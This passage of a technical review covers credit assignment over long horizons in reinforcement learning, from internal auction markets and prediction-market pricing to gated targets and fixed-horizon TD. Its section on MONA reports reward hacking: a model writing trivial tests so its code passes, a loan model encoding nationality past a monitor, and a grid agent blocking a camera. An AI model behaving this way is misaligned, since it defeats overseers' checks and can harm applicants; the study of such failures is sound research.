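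Baum and Durdanovic's system largely avoids this problem. Once a sub-agent has earned a reward, new sub-agents start with wealth equal to the largest reward so far, and the system removes any whose wealth falls below its starting level. When a puzzle has a single reward no larger than this starting wealth, every surviving sub-agent has enough wealth to bid the state's full value.

### Three payment rules in a short corridor

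In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) directly tested how payment rules affect learning from a distant reward. Their Chain environment is a corridor of six states, $s_0$ to $s_5$. Each run starts at $s_0$ and ends when the system reaches $s_5$, which gives a reward of 0.8, or after 20 steps. One sub-agent moves the system left and another moves it right. Each is a small neural network that trains on its profit from each auction separately, even when it wins several in a row.

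With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct bids for moving right rise from 0.768 at $s_0$ to 0.8 at $s_4$. The correct bid for moving left is only about 0.016 lower, because a wrong move wastes just two steps. Bids accurate to within 2% can therefore still put the wrong sub-agent in control.

Chang and colleagues compared three payment rules. Under the bucket-brigade rule, the winner pays its own bid and the previous owner receives it. Under the Vickrey rule, named after a type of auction in which honest bidding is the best strategy, the winner pays only the second-highest bid, but the previous owner receives the highest. Under the credit-conserving Vickrey rule, the winner also pays the second-highest bid, and the previous owner receives that same amount. They tested each rule with one sub-agent per action and again with each sub-agent duplicated.

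| Rule | Winner pays | Previous owner receives | Bids without duplicates | Bids with duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | Near 0 | Positive, but less accurate than credit-conserving Vickrey |
| Vickrey | Second-highest | Highest | Near correct, but left outbids right | Near correct, but left outbids right |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest | Second-highest | Near 0 | Closest to correct |

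Without duplicates, the bucket-brigade rule produced neglect because the sub-agent that moves right had no close rival. If the other sub-agent bids 0.01 at $s_4$, a bid of 0.02 wins the state and collects 0.8. The winner keeps 0.78, and the owner of $s_3$ can sell $s_4$ for only 0.02. Information about the reward has reached $s_4$, but the sub-agent there has no reason to bid more.

The credit-conserving rule failed without duplicates for a different reason. Let $p_i$ be the second-highest bid at $s_i$, which the previous owner receives. With two honest bidders, $p_i$ is the lower of their two valuations. One of them would move to $s_{i-1}$ and sell there, so $p_i \le \gamma p_{i-1}$ for every state after the first. At $s_0$, moving right leads to a sale at $s_1$, so $p_0 \le \gamma p_1$. Therefore $p_0 \le \gamma^2 p_0$, so $p_0$ must be zero, and so must $p_1$ and every later price along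 the corridor. The sub-agent at $s_4$ may value the reward correctly, but the price it pays depends on the bid of the other sub-agent, which would move away from the reward.

A duplicate sub-agent removes this problem. The second-highest bid then comes from another sub-agent that would also move right, so the price at each state is 0.99 times the price at the next state, which is the Bellman equation.

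The Vickrey rule without credit conservation creates money at each sale, equal to the gap between the two highest bids. Each extra step in the corridor loses about 0.008 to discounting but adds a sale. If the bids of two duplicates scatter around the same average with a standard deviation of 0.014, the higher one exceeds the average by about 0.008. With any more scatter, wandering earns more than going straight to the reward. This calculation, which is new here, shows that a small bubble is enough to reverse the choice. Chang and colleagues found such bubbles both with and without duplicates, and warn that the system may go back and forth without reaching the goal.

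In one of their examples, two sub-agents value winning at 1 and 2 but bid 100 and 0. Neither can gain by changing its bid, because the first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to win. The previous owner should receive 2, but it receives 100 under the Vickrey rule and nothing under the credit-conserving one.

Chang and colleagues prove that correct bids are an equilibrium under the Vickrey rule, and that with duplicates the top two bids are then equal, so credit is conserved. The proof doesn't show that learning reaches this equilibrium. This matters in the experiment, where learners' bids are noisy, so even duplicates rarely bid the same amount. Credit-conserving Vickrey with duplicates learned the best route fastest, while the systems without duplicates failed to find it.

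Noise can also make the successful rule undervalue distant rewards in a longer chain. If only two duplicates compete, with the same scatter of 0.014, each sale passes back about 0.008 less than the average bid. The loss is about 0.03 over four sales, but over about 100 sales it would reach the full 0.8, even without discounting. Less noisy bids or more duplicates would reduce the loss. Chang and colleagues' larger tests involve too few sales to show how serious this is. In one, the system had to combine only two image transformations.

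### Economy of Minds

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) used language models as the sub-agents. They share one model with fixed weights and differ only in their prompts, which determine when they bid and what they do. Each winner pays its bid to the previous winner, and the last one to act collects the final reward. The system removes sub-agents that run out of money, creates new ones by modifying the prompts of rich ones, and rewrites the prompts of those that fail.

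The first time a new sub-agent can act, it bids slightly more than its strongest competitor, so it wins at least once. Its bid never changes after that. A sub-agent that bids too high goes bankrupt, while a later newcomer can outbid one that bids too low and still make a profit. Qi and colleagues also tried bids proportional to wealth and bids written by the language model, but fixed bids worked best. They note that Baum had also found that adjustable bids could produce speculative bubbles.

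In a situation that keeps recurring, the highest surviving bid provably ends up between $V^* - \varepsilon$ and $V^*$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest amount by which a newcomer outbids its rivals and $V^*$ is the best average income a sub-agent can get from acting there. The proof assumes that this income doesn't drift over time and that good newcomers keep arriving whenever bids are too low.

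$V^*$ includes the resale price, so the theorem ties each bid to the next one and only the last bid directly to the reward. If every bid falls short by $\varepsilon$, the shortfalls add up. With a final reward of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, the first bid in a chain of 50 turns could be close to zero. Bids can't settle too high under these conditions, because the last bidder would go bankrupt if it paid more than the reward, and each earlier bidder is limited in the same way by the bid after it. The errors are therefore all underestimates, and neglect of the reward grows with distance from it.

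Qi and colleagues also show that a sub-agent's credit matches the Bellman equation if the next winner's average payment equals the discounted value of what follows. This assumes that the next price is right, which is the main thing in doubt. The fixed bids make this condition harder to meet, because a sub-agent that checks solutions bids the same for a promising draft as for a hopeless one. The sub-agent that wrote the draft therefore earns the same either way, unless different sub-agents respond to good and bad drafts.

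In school competition mathematics, Qi and colleagues started with sub-agents that could write only short passages. The sub-agents' accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, compared with 51.9% for the same model working alone without that limit. The average over runs was 43.9%, so the market did not reliably beat the single model. On questions about company finances, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without auctions and 26.0% without new sub-agents based on failures. Most of the gain on this test therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts, and less from using prices to choose which sub-agent acts.

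Collusion can weaken the bankruptcy rule. If two sub-agents keep selling the state to each other, their payments cancel out and leave their combined wealth unchanged, whatever the prices. Qi and colleagues conclude that such a group can survive as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders.

### A swarm whose bids set the discount

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, let training change the models themselves. Three language-model agents, each with its own weights and role, take turns on a task. At each turn the agent with the highest bid acts. A bid is now a fraction between 0 and 1, and it determines how much of the later value the winner passes back:

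$$v_t = r_t + b_{t+1}v_{t+1}, \qquad \text{credit}_t = (1-b_t)\,v_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$ and $v_t$ is the value that reaches that turn. A reward $k$ turns later enters $v_t$ multiplied by all $k$ bids in between. If every winner bids 0.9, a reward 20 turns away has $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of its original weight. The bids therefore act as discount factors, and they can change at every turn.

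| Bid at every turn | Weight after 20 turns | Weight after 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 0.0002% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 4.6% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 55% |

In this system, a bid determines both which agent acts and how much credit passes back to earlier actions. Suppose all three agents are unsure what to do and the winner bids only 0.1. That one turn cuts the credit for everything before it by 90%, even if the earlier actions were essential. By the weight test, this is excess discounting relative to the undiscounted total reward.

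Agents learn how to bid from the outcomes of complete tasks. At a turn where at least two agents made a nonzero bid, the training procedure returns to the saved state, lets the runner-up act instead, and runs the task to the end. It then makes the bid that led to the higher total reward more likely. An agent can therefore learn to bid for an early turn because of a distant result, even though the training for its actions at that turn gives that result very little weight.

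The swarm outscored a single model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, by 41.5 to 20.3 on making an iron pickaxe in Minecraft and by 21.0% to 9.0% on research questions. But the single model used a discount factor of 0.95, which reduces a reward 63 turns away to 4% of its value, so the comparison doesn't show that the swarm handles distant rewards better than an undiscounted learner would.

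In another test, Xu, Qi and colleagues replaced the bids with random numbers between 0 and 1 when assigning credit, but still used the real bids to choose which agent acted. The reward in Minecraft fell from about 42 to 31. On average, random fractions leave about a millionth of a reward's weight after 20 turns, so an agent trained this way learns almost nothing about what to do from distant rewards. The system still kept about three quarters of its reward, which suggests that this task doesn't depend much on long-range credit. The game gives rewards for intermediate steps, such as making a crafting table, and the bids were still trained on complete outcomes.

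### Bets that take years to settle

A sub-agent that sells after one turn gets its money back quickly, but a trader who bets on the final outcome may have to wait years to be paid, and the wait affects the price.

Consider a prediction market, where a "yes" share pays 1 if an event happens and a "no" share pays 1 if it doesn't. Together they cost 1. Suppose the event has a 1% chance and the market settles in five years. A "no" share is almost certain to pay, but a trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere will give at most

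$$\frac{0.99}{1.04^5} = 0.81$$

for it. She therefore won't bet against the event unless a "yes" share costs more than 0.19. Nobody with her beliefs would buy "yes" at more than 0.008 either. Between those two prices she doesn't trade, so an event with a 1% chance can keep a price of 0.19 even if every trader knows the true odds.

| Years to settlement | Most she will pay for "no" | Highest price at which a 1% event can stay |
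|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The opposite error is just as possible, since the price of an event with a 99% chance can stay at 0.81. The price may also fail to respond to news. If a "yes" share costs 0.15 and the chance rises from 1% to 10%, neither share becomes worth buying, so the price need not move at all, which is complete neglect by the weight test.

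Resale doesn't remove the problem. With four years left, the event's price can stay as high as 0.15, so a trader who buys "no" at 0.81 and sells it a year later at 0.85 earns only the 4% she could have earned elsewhere. Prices can therefore satisfy the one-step pricing equation every year and still differ widely from the odds. If the exchange paid 4% interest on money held in open bets, the range would shrink to a single price.

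Data from real prediction markets fit this account. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen (2013) studied a large set of transactions and found that prices matched the odds reasonably well shortly before settlement. For events further away, likely outcomes were priced too low and unlikely ones too high, and only traders with fairly low discount rates could have profited from the errors. The cost of waiting explains why such errors would grow with time to settlement. It can't explain all of them, because bettors also overpay for unlikely winners in horse races that finish within minutes.

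An internal market could have the same problem if its sub-agents bet directly on final outcomes. Their money would earn no interest, but a sub-agent with its wealth in a bet that settles 1,000 steps later can't use that wealth until then. Selling the state at each step avoids this by making every sub-agent rely on the next price.

### What logical induction guarantees

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction* in 2016 as a theoretical method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. As Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe it, the probabilities are prices in a prediction market that pays off, roughly, when someone proves a statement. The method guarantees that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

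Money in this market earns no interest, so there is no cost of waiting like the one that allowed a price of 0.19 for a 1% event. Suppose a fast program generates an endless list of statements that are all provable, though the proofs take ever longer to find. If the market kept pricing such statements at 0.81, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof, collect 1, and buy another, with no limit on her profits. Prices must therefore approach 1 along the list, often long before the proofs arrive.

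The guarantee is weaker when the answers follow no pattern that a trader can exploit with certainty. If each question in a series settles before the next one needs a price, the average pricing error shrinks to zero. If answers arrive much later, the theory guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero. Prices may stay too high for one long stretch and too low for another, because a trader with a limit on her losses can't place unlimited bets while she waits for the answers.

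The guarantee also doesn't constrain prices on any particular date. Changing the prices on a finite number of days can't give a trader unlimited profits, so a market that meets the condition still meets it after the change. If a single question settles in five years, logical induction therefore allows any price for it until then.

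## Design choices that change how distant outcomes are valued

Raising the discount factor helps a learner that neglects the distant future only if heavy discounting caused the neglect. It doesn't speed up slow propagation, and it lets more error accumulate. A designer therefore has to find out which fault a learner has before choosing a remedy. Earlier sections covered four remedies and the faults they correct: training a language model's critic on full outcomes, giving a learner memory when its states look alike, adding a second estimator to counter the bias from taking the maximum of noisy estimates, and duplicating the bidders in an internal market.

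### Longer targets and recorded mistakes

An n-step target shortens a chain of $H$ estimates to $H/n$, so information about a distant reward arrives sooner and fewer residuals add up. But the observed rewards in the target depend on the actions that were taken. If a robot's records contain a good move followed by a clumsy one, the target lowers the estimated value of the good move, even though a better policy would never make the clumsy one.

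Xu and colleagues combine both effects in an approximate formula for the error at the start of a task:

$$\text{RMSE}(\varepsilon_0)^2 \approx \frac{H}{n}L^{(n)} + \left(1-\frac1n\right)^2 H^2\bar A^2.$$

$L^{(n)}$ is the mean squared gap between the estimates and their n-step targets. $\bar A$ is the value that the average recorded action loses compared with what the learner's own policy would do. The table applies the formula to the earlier 400-step example, with $L^{(n)}$ fixed at 0.01:

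| Loss per recorded action | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=5$ | $n=20$ | $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 1.43 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 0.005 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.83 | 1.95 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.45 | 3.32 | 3.83 | 3.97 |

Long targets do much better when the records are nearly perfect, but every multi-step target does worse than a single step when each action loses 0.01. Recorded mistakes only push values down, so more data of the same quality doesn't average the error away.

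Older methods correct for the mistakes by weighting each recorded action by its probability under the learner's policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. Many robot policies now generate actions by gradually transforming random noise and don't supply these probabilities.

### A gate on each recorded action

Xu and colleagues let a target continue through a recorded action only if the action looks good enough. The program draws $N$ alternatives from a model that imitates the data. If the critic values the recorded action at least as highly as the best alternative, the gate $c$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Working backward from the end of a recorded stretch, the target is

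$$Y_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\, c_{t+1}\,[\,Y_{t+1} - Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\,],$$

where $V$ is the value of what the learner's own policy would do next and $Q$ is the value of the recorded action.

Suppose this step has no reward or discounting. The critic values the recorded next action at 10 and the best alternative at 9, while the later records give the recorded action a target of 14. The gate opens and the target is $9 + (14-10) = 13$. If the best alternative were valued at 12, the gate would close and the target would be 12, regardless of the later records.

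When values are stored exactly in a table, a gate leaves the correct values unchanged if it never exceeds the probability ratio used in older methods. For a policy that very strongly favours high-valued actions, the unknown probabilities cancel out of that ratio, leaving only the comparison of values. This justifies the gate in theory, but the critic in a real task is never exact.

On six groups of simulated robot tasks lasting 500 to 4,000 steps, the gated method had a mean success rate of 74%, compared with 49% for the best TD baseline, which used 8-step targets. A version with the same 16-step windows but no gate did worst on average. On a task that involved arranging three cubes, the gated method had a 54% success rate, while both ungated multi-step methods had a 0% success rate.

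Xu and colleagues found that the gate left 77% of targets one step long, extended 17% to two steps, and never used more than six of the 16 steps available. They conclude that the method works by choosing which targets to extend. I think this conclusion needs one more control, because a recorded action no better than the four alternatives would still rank first one time in five, which is close to the 23% of targets the gate extended. Comparing the gate with a learner that extends the same share of targets at random would show how much of the gain comes from recognising good actions and how much from keeping most targets short.

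The gate requires extra samples and critic evaluations at each recorded step, though learners that already pick the best of several samples do most of this work anyway. Its main weakness is that it relies on the critic's ranking. If the critic's estimates don't yet reflect a distant benefit, the gate may reject the action that leads to it. Mean success fell from 0.60 with four alternatives to 0.46 with 16, though that test also changed the number of samples used for acting.

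### Penalties for inconsistent values

In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) keep the one-step target and use longer records only as a check. Their method, LQL, relies on the fact that an optimal policy can't do worse on average than any recorded sequence of actions.

Suppose a recorded run earned 3 and reached a state worth 6, but the critic values the run's first action at only 5. One penalty pushes this estimate up towards 9. A second penalty lowers estimates that are too high. Suppose the critic values the best action in some state at 5, and a recorded run from there lost 2 before reaching an action that the critic values at 10. The earlier state would then have to be worth at least 8, so the penalty pushes the 10 down towards 7. Both penalties are zero when the values are already consistent, so a poor recorded move doesn't lower the value of the good move before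 it.

The largest gain came in a maze that takes a simulated humanoid thousands of steps to cross. LQL with 64-step records succeeded in 75.7% of attempts. One-step TD never succeeded, and n-step TD peaked at 38.4% with four steps and fell to 6.1% with 64. LQL's extra calculations slowed each update by 4.7% on average across the main tests.

One-step TD's value estimates in the maze were too high, so it did not fail by undervaluing the distant goal. Every reward was −1 or 0, so no true value could be above zero, yet in 14 of 15 runs the average estimate rose above zero and kept growing, to more than 900. LQL's downward penalty prevented this, so at least part of its advantage comes from stopping runaway overvaluation.

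LQL can overvalue states when outcomes are random, because the return from a lucky run is not a true lower bound on a state's value. Suppose a first state always leads to a second, which gives a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability. One-step TD values both states at 10. LQL's upward penalty acts on the first state only after lucky runs, so with the two terms weighted equally, its estimate settles at 13.3. Abraham and colleagues tested for this problem by adding random noise to the robots' actions, but LQL matched or beat one-step TD at every noise level.

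When Xu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of critic targets per update, the gated method averaged 74% and LQL 62%. Both scored 30% or less on the largest humanoid maze in that comparison, far below LQL's result in its own study. The ranking probably depends on the length of the records and the amount of computation.

### Choosing several actions at once

Action chunking treats several actions as a single decision, so a robot that commits to eight moves needs one estimate instead of eight. The critic values the whole chunk, so the rewards during those moves don't bias it. Errors also grow less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant error in each target can grow up to 100-fold with single steps, but only about 20-fold with chunks of five.

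The robot can't react to anything that happens during a chunk, and it has many more options to search. A humanoid that sets 21 numbers at each step has to choose 168 for a chunk of eight steps. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, plain chunking solved the two-cube task every time but scored zero on both humanoid mazes. Adding the gate to chunks raised the average over all six groups from 45% to 81%. On eight longer tasks for robot arms, gated chunks reached 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step targets, though each of these results comes from a single training run.

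In Chunk-Guided Q-Learning, Song and colleagues try to keep the robot's ability to react. They train one critic on chunks and another on single steps, and pull the single-step critic towards the chunk critic. The robot then acts one step at a time. The success rates are percentages:

| Tasks | Single steps | Chunks | Single steps guided by chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 38 | 57 | 76 |
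| Walking through mazes | 49 | 8 | 35 |

The chunk-based critic worked poorly for walking, which requires constant small corrections, so pulling the single-step critic towards it made the single-step critic worse. Results also depended heavily on the strength of the pull, so a designer has to tune it for each task.

Longer targets can't help when the policy limits performance, as it seemed to when a robot had to arrange eight cubes. Park and colleagues therefore built SHARSA, which also shortens the policy's problem. An upper level generates several subgoals that appear reachable within $n$ steps, based on the recorded data, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. A lower level imitates the recorded moves that lead to such subgoals. Updates to the upper level's value estimates carry information back $n$ steps at a time.

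SHARSA and a variant were the only methods to achieve nontrivial success on all four of the hardest tasks, though neither mastered them all. Imitating the data with a two-level policy was alone enough to improve results on the cube tasks, which supports the view that the policy was the obstacle there. SHARSA assumes that short stretches of the recorded data are close to optimal, so mistakes in the data remain a problem.

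### Separate values for separate horizons

A single estimate combines near and distant rewards, which may need different training. Romoff and colleagues split it into parts with a method called TD(Δ). The first part is the value at a low discount factor. Each further part, $W_z$, is the difference between the values at two neighbouring discount factors:

$$W_z(s) = E\big[(\gamma_z-\gamma_{z-1})\,V_{\gamma_{z-1}}(s') + \gamma_z W_z(s')\big].$$

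In the plantation example, the saplings are worth 25 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 81 at 0.9, so the second part is $81 - 25 = 56$. Young wood is worth 50 at the lower factor and 90 at the higher one, a difference of 40, so the equation also gives $0.4 \times 50 + 0.9 \times 40 = 56$.

If all the parts of TD(Δ) use matching settings, it produces exactly the same estimates as ordinary TD. Any benefit comes from training the parts differently, for example with short targets and fast learning for the near future and longer targets for the distant future. In tests on nine Atari games, TD(Δ) clearly beat a standard algorithm on Q*bert, Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, where the player scores about 12 or 13 times per 100 steps. It did much worse than the standard algorithm on Zaxxon and Wizard of Wor, where the player scores about once per 100 steps. On Zaxxon, TD(Δ) scored 396 and the standard algorithm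 scored 7,366.

The long-horizon parts learn from the short-horizon ones, so early errors in the short-horizon values bias the whole estimate towards the near future. Raising the shortest horizon brought the results on those two games back to about the standard level. TD(Δ) can therefore introduce neglect in tasks with rare rewards, where neglect matters most.

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, use separate values for exact numbers of steps. The value for $h$ steps learns from the value for $h-1$ steps:

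$$V^h(S_t) \leftarrow V^h(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V^{h-1}(S_{t+1}) - V^h(S_t)\,], \qquad V^0 = 0.$$

For the plantation, the one-step values are 100 for mature wood and 0 for the rest. The two-step value of young wood is 90, and the three-step value of saplings is 81. No estimate is its own training target, and the chain starts from a value known exactly. This rules out the arbitrary constant that ordinary TD could add to every value when $\gamma$ was 1 and the task never ended.

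Fixed-horizon TD also prevents a form of instability. When a learner bootstraps, approximates its values and uses data from another policy, its estimates can grow without limit. In Leemon Baird's seven-state example, this happens even though every reward is zero. With 100 horizons, fixed-horizon TD's values drifted in the same way at first, but then settled at the correct value of zero.

The learner needs a separate value for every horizon, so looking 10,000 steps ahead takes 10,000 updates per move. Using 100-step targets reduces this to about 199 operations, but only when the learner is evaluating a fixed policy. A learner that chooses its own actions needs the intermediate horizons, because the best action with 50 steps left may differ from the best with 60. A neural network can share most of its calculations between horizons. De Asis and colleagues trained one with 64 horizons on a simulated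 moon landing, and it learned more steadily than DQN.

Rewards beyond the longest horizon get no weight. Even so, in a slippery maze that takes an optimal player 62 steps on average, a learner with a horizon of 16 did better than learners with longer horizons, because predictions of the later steps were mostly noise. This matches the finding that a planner with little data can do better by discounting more heavily.

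Fixed horizons also let designers check the reward predicted at each distance. For example, the 50-step value minus the 49-step value is the reward expected on the 50th step. A designer can compare such forecasts with the rewards that follow, or apply the variance-ratio test across distances.

In 2025 Seohong Park and colleagues proposed Transitive RL to avoid long chains. It estimates the distance to a goal by combining the distance to a halfway point with the distance from there to the goal. Doubling the length of a route adds one link to the chain, so a task of 4,096 steps needs about 12 links. The method depends on the structure of goal-reaching tasks and doesn't apply to arbitrary rewards.

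### How often a learner needs the true outcome

Shorter chains reduce error, but values also need something to tie them to the world. Occasional true outcomes can do this, as the world of worthless actions showed, and the same reasoning shows how often a learner needs them. Suppose every one-step target is too high by 0.01, and a share $p$ of the updates at every state uses the true outcome instead. Without discounting, the value error in one state is $1-p$ times the sum of 0.01 and the error in the next. Over 400 steps this gives:

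| Share of updates that use outcomes | Value error at the start |
|---|---|
| None | 4.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.29 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.97 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 |

True outcomes make a large difference once their share is well above one divided by the horizon. A longer task therefore needs a smaller share of them to keep the error from growing further, but each one takes longer to collect. They must also come from the policy that the learner is valuing, or they carry the same bias as recorded mistakes.

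Occasionally updating toward the full outcome helps much less when states look alike. In the identical corridor, if a fraction $p$ of updates used the true outcome, the cue's value would be $1-p$ times the average outcome plus $p$ times the true outcome. Using outcomes for one update in ten would therefore recover only a tenth of the difference between the red and blue cues. To recover all of it, the learner needs memory, or needs to use full outcomes for every update at the cue.

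### Selection by results

An outcome can also correct a learner without entering its training targets. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as two nested loops. A slow outer loop, such as bankruptcy or natural selection, acts on real results. A fast inner loop, such as a company's planning or an animal's brain, learns much more from each experience but may optimize for the wrong thing. The outer loop limits how far the inner one can go wrong.

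The drawback of selection is that it uses very little information. When a firm goes bankrupt after making millions of decisions, the bankruptcy is a single yes-or-no result for all of them. If a change in management raised the survival rate from 50% to 52%, a researcher would need about 9,800 firms with the change and 9,800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

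Selection also requires winners to copy themselves accurately. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that companies can't do this, because a new division rarely inherits what made its parent successful. Programs can be copied perfectly, so an outer loop of selection should work better for them. Bankruptcy in the Hayek machine is one example of such selection, although it acts on single sub-agents whose income depends on the next price. Selecting on the whole system's final reward would anchor the learner more strongly but work more slowly. The case for this remedy rests mostly on analogy, since the essay doesn't measure how much a given amount of selection improves an inner learner.

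### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed the *surrogate index* for outcomes that take too long for either approach. Researchers first use older data to learn how several early results together predict the final one. They then run a new experiment, measure only the early results, and use the predicted final outcome in place of an observed one.

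The researchers tested the method on a Californian experiment that randomly assigned people to a job-training programme, using nine years of employment records to check the predictions. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than when they used the nine-year outcomes directly. The index removes later variation in employment that is unrelated to the programme, much as TD learning reduces noise when many paths pass through the same state.

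The method assumes that the programme affects the final outcome only through the early results in the index. It also needs early and final results to be related in the same way in the old data and in the experiment. Suppose one programme teaches a lasting skill and another places people in temporary jobs, and both raise early employment by five points. An index based only on early employment would predict the same long-run benefit for both, which is the same problem as with the shared checkout page. Adding wages or job type to the index might correct it. Athey and her co-authors also derive limits on how large the bias can be when the assumption fails. Most other short-term measures have no such limits.

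### Interest, taxes and votes for patient investors

Interest on open bets reduces the mispricing that arises when a prediction market ties up traders' money for years. In the earlier example of an event with a 1% chance and five years to settlement, 2% interest would lower the highest sustainable price from 0.19 to 0.11.

Kalshi, an American exchange, began paying interest on open positions in 2024, so the rule is practical. This doesn't show that its long-dated prices became more accurate. A good test would compare similar contracts with and without interest over several years. The exchange also has to invest the stakes safely, and interest doesn't stop some bettors from favoring long shots.

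Governments have taxed trading to discourage quick resale. Sweden taxed share trades in the 1980s and doubled the rate in 1986. Steven Umlauf found that prices did not become less volatile, and that 60% of the trading in the eleven most active shares moved to London. France introduced a smaller tax in 2012. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann found that shares passed from short-term to long-term investors, but the market became less liquid and prices did not improve. A tax also falls on traders who correct mispricing, and trading costs already deter them in the market for long-dated swaps.

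France also tried to reward loyal shareholders with a 2014 law that gave two votes to each share held by the same owner for at least two years, unless a company's shareholders voted to keep one vote per share. Many companies opted out. Thomas Bourveau, François Brochet and Alexandre Garel found that foreign institutions reduced their holdings in companies that kept the double votes. Extra votes help large owners keep control, which is different from making anyone value distant profits more.

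The evidence for changing managers' pay is stronger. Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal compared American companies where shareholders narrowly passed or narrowly rejected proposals to tie pay to long-term results. The companies that passed them became more valuable, earned more and invested more in innovation. The two groups were similar because the votes were close, but the result may not apply to companies where such a proposal wouldn't come close to passing.

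### When a designer wants a short horizon

Most of these remedies tie values more closely to measured outcomes, which can do harm if the measure is wrong. A program is *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Some hacks take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect undeserved rewards later. A learner that values distant rewards correctly will learn hacks like this.

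Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive by shortening the horizon to a single step. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Suppose disabling a sensor earns nothing now and 10 later. Ordinary training credits the action with the 10. MONA credits it only with the overseer's approval, and an overseer who sees no good reason to disable the sensor won't approve.

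Such an agent is a speculative value learner that takes its estimate of the future from an overseer. The designer deliberately never corrects that estimate with the results of the agent's actions. By the weight test, later rewards have no direct weight, and distant consequences count only as far as the overseer foresees them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The pattern held across ten training runs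 of each method.

In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more positively or negatively depending on nationality. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's performance dropped sharply, which confirmed that it was using nationality to decide. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

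In the loan experiment, the researchers once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information. The experiment therefore shows that long-horizon training can produce a hidden code, but not that the monitor's penalty caused it.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it records a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's judgement and varied the horizon, agents with very short horizons failed to solve the task, those with middling horizons solved it properly, and those with long horizons learned to block the camera.

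### The overseer as the new limit

MONA discourages unexpected strategies, including good ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later thought brilliant. An overseer who relied on human judgement would not have approved it. A system trained with MONA could still exceed human ability, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. But it will usually earn less measured reward than a system trained in the ordinary way. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

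Basing approval on what actually happens next can bring the hack back. In the loan setting, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the rewritten text. The model then learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. Asking better forecasters may have the same effect. If the overseer relied on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden code, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve the hack.

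The overseer's judgement then limits what the agent can learn. If she underrates effects that are ten years away, the agent will too, and more experience won't correct it. She could study past results and revise her standards, but each revision brings back some of the agent's incentive to influence those results. I think the objection is right, but it is a reason to use MONA selectively. MONA makes sense where the measured outcome is untrustworthy and a hidden failure would do great harm. It lowers performance for little gain where the outcome is hard to fake, as in a game of Go.

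MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the stored answers. MONA doesn't remove bad habits or plans that a model acquired elsewhere, since it only stops this stage of training from rewarding them. The evidence comes from two tasks of two steps each and a toy grid, which gives little basis for judging how well an overseer could guide an agent through hundreds of steps.

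### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward information arrives slowly | Longer targets, or a critic trained on outcomes | Noisier targets; bias from recorded mistakes | Strong in theory and in several kinds of task |
| Errors add up over many steps | Gated targets | Relies on the critic's ranking | Good on simulated robots; no test of a random gate |
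| Values drift far from what records allow | Penalties for inconsistent values | Overvaluation after lucky runs | Good on simulated robots |
| Chain of decisions is too long | Action chunks or subgoals | Slow reactions; needs good records | Good for handling objects, poor for chunks in walking |
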